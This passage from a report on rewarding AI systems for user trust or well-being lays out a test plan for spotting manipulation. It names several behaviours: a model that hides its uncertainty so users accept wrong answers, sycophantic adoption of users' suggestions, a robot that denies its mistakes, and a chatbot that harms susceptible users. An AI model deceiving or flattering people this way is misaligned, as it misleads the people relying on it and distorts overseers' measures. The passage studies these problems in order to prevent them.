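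Suppose someone keeps asking whether an ambiguous message means that another person likes them. Each comforting reply may earn a good rating, while weeks of such replies delay an honest look at the situation. Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal that could account for this harm. The first takes the fewest resources and scores each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's perspective. The second takes more resources and trains a model to predict how a conversation will eventually turn out. The third takes the most and compares whole conversations by results such as how much people later regret their decisions.

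Anderson and colleagues note that potential-based shaping can help with the delay, but the developer still has to define well-being. They offer no experiment to support the proposal, and they accept that follow-up surveys can be biased, incomplete and intrusive. They reply that developers already optimise for engagement, which also affects people's lives, without checking the long-term results.

A model could raise people's reported life satisfaction, even in a later survey, by persuading them that their lives had improved. Outcomes that others can check, such as whether someone repaid a debt or kept exercising, are harder to fake, but they cover less of what people mean by well-being.

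### When trust rises and appropriate reliance falls

*Appropriate reliance* means accepting a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. It can fall while trust rises. Suppose a language model answers 100 questions, 70 of them correctly. After its developer adds a reward for trust, it is no more accurate, but it stops admitting when it is unsure. These invented figures show how people might respond:

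| | Without the trust term | With the trust term |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating, out of 100 | 60 | 75 |
| Right answers accepted | 56 of 70 (80%) | 63 of 70 (90%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 9 of 30 (30%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Appropriate decisions | 56 + 21 = 77 | 63 + 6 = 69 |

Trust has risen by 15 points, and people accept 87 answers instead of 65. But they have lost most of their ability to tell good answers from bad ones, since the gap between the two acceptance rates has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 10. A developer who looked only at trust or total use would miss this loss and call the term a success.

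The total number of appropriate decisions can rise despite this loss. If the model were right 95 times out of 100 and the acceptance rates stayed the same, the total would rise from 79.5 to 86.5, because there would be few wrong answers to reject. People would accept 9.5 more right answers and 2.5 more wrong ones. That is an improvement only if the harm from accepting a wrong answer is less than 3.8 times the benefit of accepting a right one. The developer should therefore report both acceptance rates and estimate the harm from each kind of error.

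### A test plan

The designer should set the limits before training, so that a pleasing rise in trust doesn't influence where they are set. Each test below compares systems trained with and without the term.

| Test | Remove the term if |
|---|---|
| Report task return separately | The loss is larger than the agreed limit |
| Measure the attitude by a method not used in training | The training measure rises but this one doesn't |
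| Compare reliance when the system is right and when it is wrong | The harm from accepting more wrong advice outweighs the benefit of accepting more right advice |
| Try several weights, including zero | No positive weight improves the attitude without making reliance worse |
| Try different models of people | The benefit depends on one model, or some group is worse off than at weight zero |
| Measure again after a delay | The gain disappears once people know how things turned out |
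| Tell people how the system gained their approval | Their approval falls below the level at weight zero |

If the training reward uses a slider for overall trust, the independent measure could be a questionnaire that scores ability and integrity separately, or a choice with consequences. Conlon and Schwardmann, for example, asked participants whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later decision, and their answers could affect which one they got. Flattery can influence both measures. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, it raised ability and integrity scores as well as people's willingness to return, so the plan also needs measures of what people do with the advice.

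The reliance test needs enough wrong advice to give a clear result. Someone who sees 20 answers from a model that is 95% accurate will see only one mistake on average, so researchers may have to plant errors in low-stakes tasks and tell participants afterwards. For a language model, they should also test how it responds to correct and incorrect claims. In the study by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, Claude Opus 5 adopted users' suggestions 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. Half of the suggestions were correct, so the lower rate alone does not show that Opus 5 is better. Opus 5 also adopted suggestions from credible sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

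Testing a single positive weight isn't enough. The delivery robot denies its mistakes at a weight of 20 and corrects them at 40, so a designer who tried only 20 would reject a term that works at 40. The run at weight zero shows how much manipulation comes from the task reward and whether ordinary training would have improved the attitude anyway.

The models of people should differ in how they respond to advice, since a robot with the wrong model can misjudge what its advice will do. They should also include a few people who are easy to influence, and the designer should report the results for those people separately. If a chatbot behaves harmfully in 90% of its conversations with a susceptible 2% of users and never with anyone else, 1.8% of all conversations are harmful. A random sample of 100 conversations would then have about a 16% chance of containing no harmful ones, while 100 conversations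 with susceptible users would contain about 90 harmful ones.

The right delay depends on the advice. A day may be enough to judge advice about a travel booking, while advice about a relationship may take months. Researchers should try to reach everyone who started the study, because people who felt misled may have stopped using the system. If only the satisfied users answer, trust will seem to last longer than it did.

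For the last test, researchers could tell participants that the system learned to sound certain because people rated certain answers more highly, then ask again how much they trust it. Participants who trust the system because its advice is accurate have little reason to change their minds. Researchers should also tell a comparison group how the system without the reward term was trained, since any account of a system's training might lower trust a little.

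The test is less reliable when the system has changed what people want. Bob the conspiracy theorist, for example, would approve of how he became one. Researchers should therefore also show the same description to people who haven't used the system. Disclosure alone doesn't protect users. Participants in a study by Cheng and colleagues trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI rather than a person, but it affected their view of the dispute just as much.
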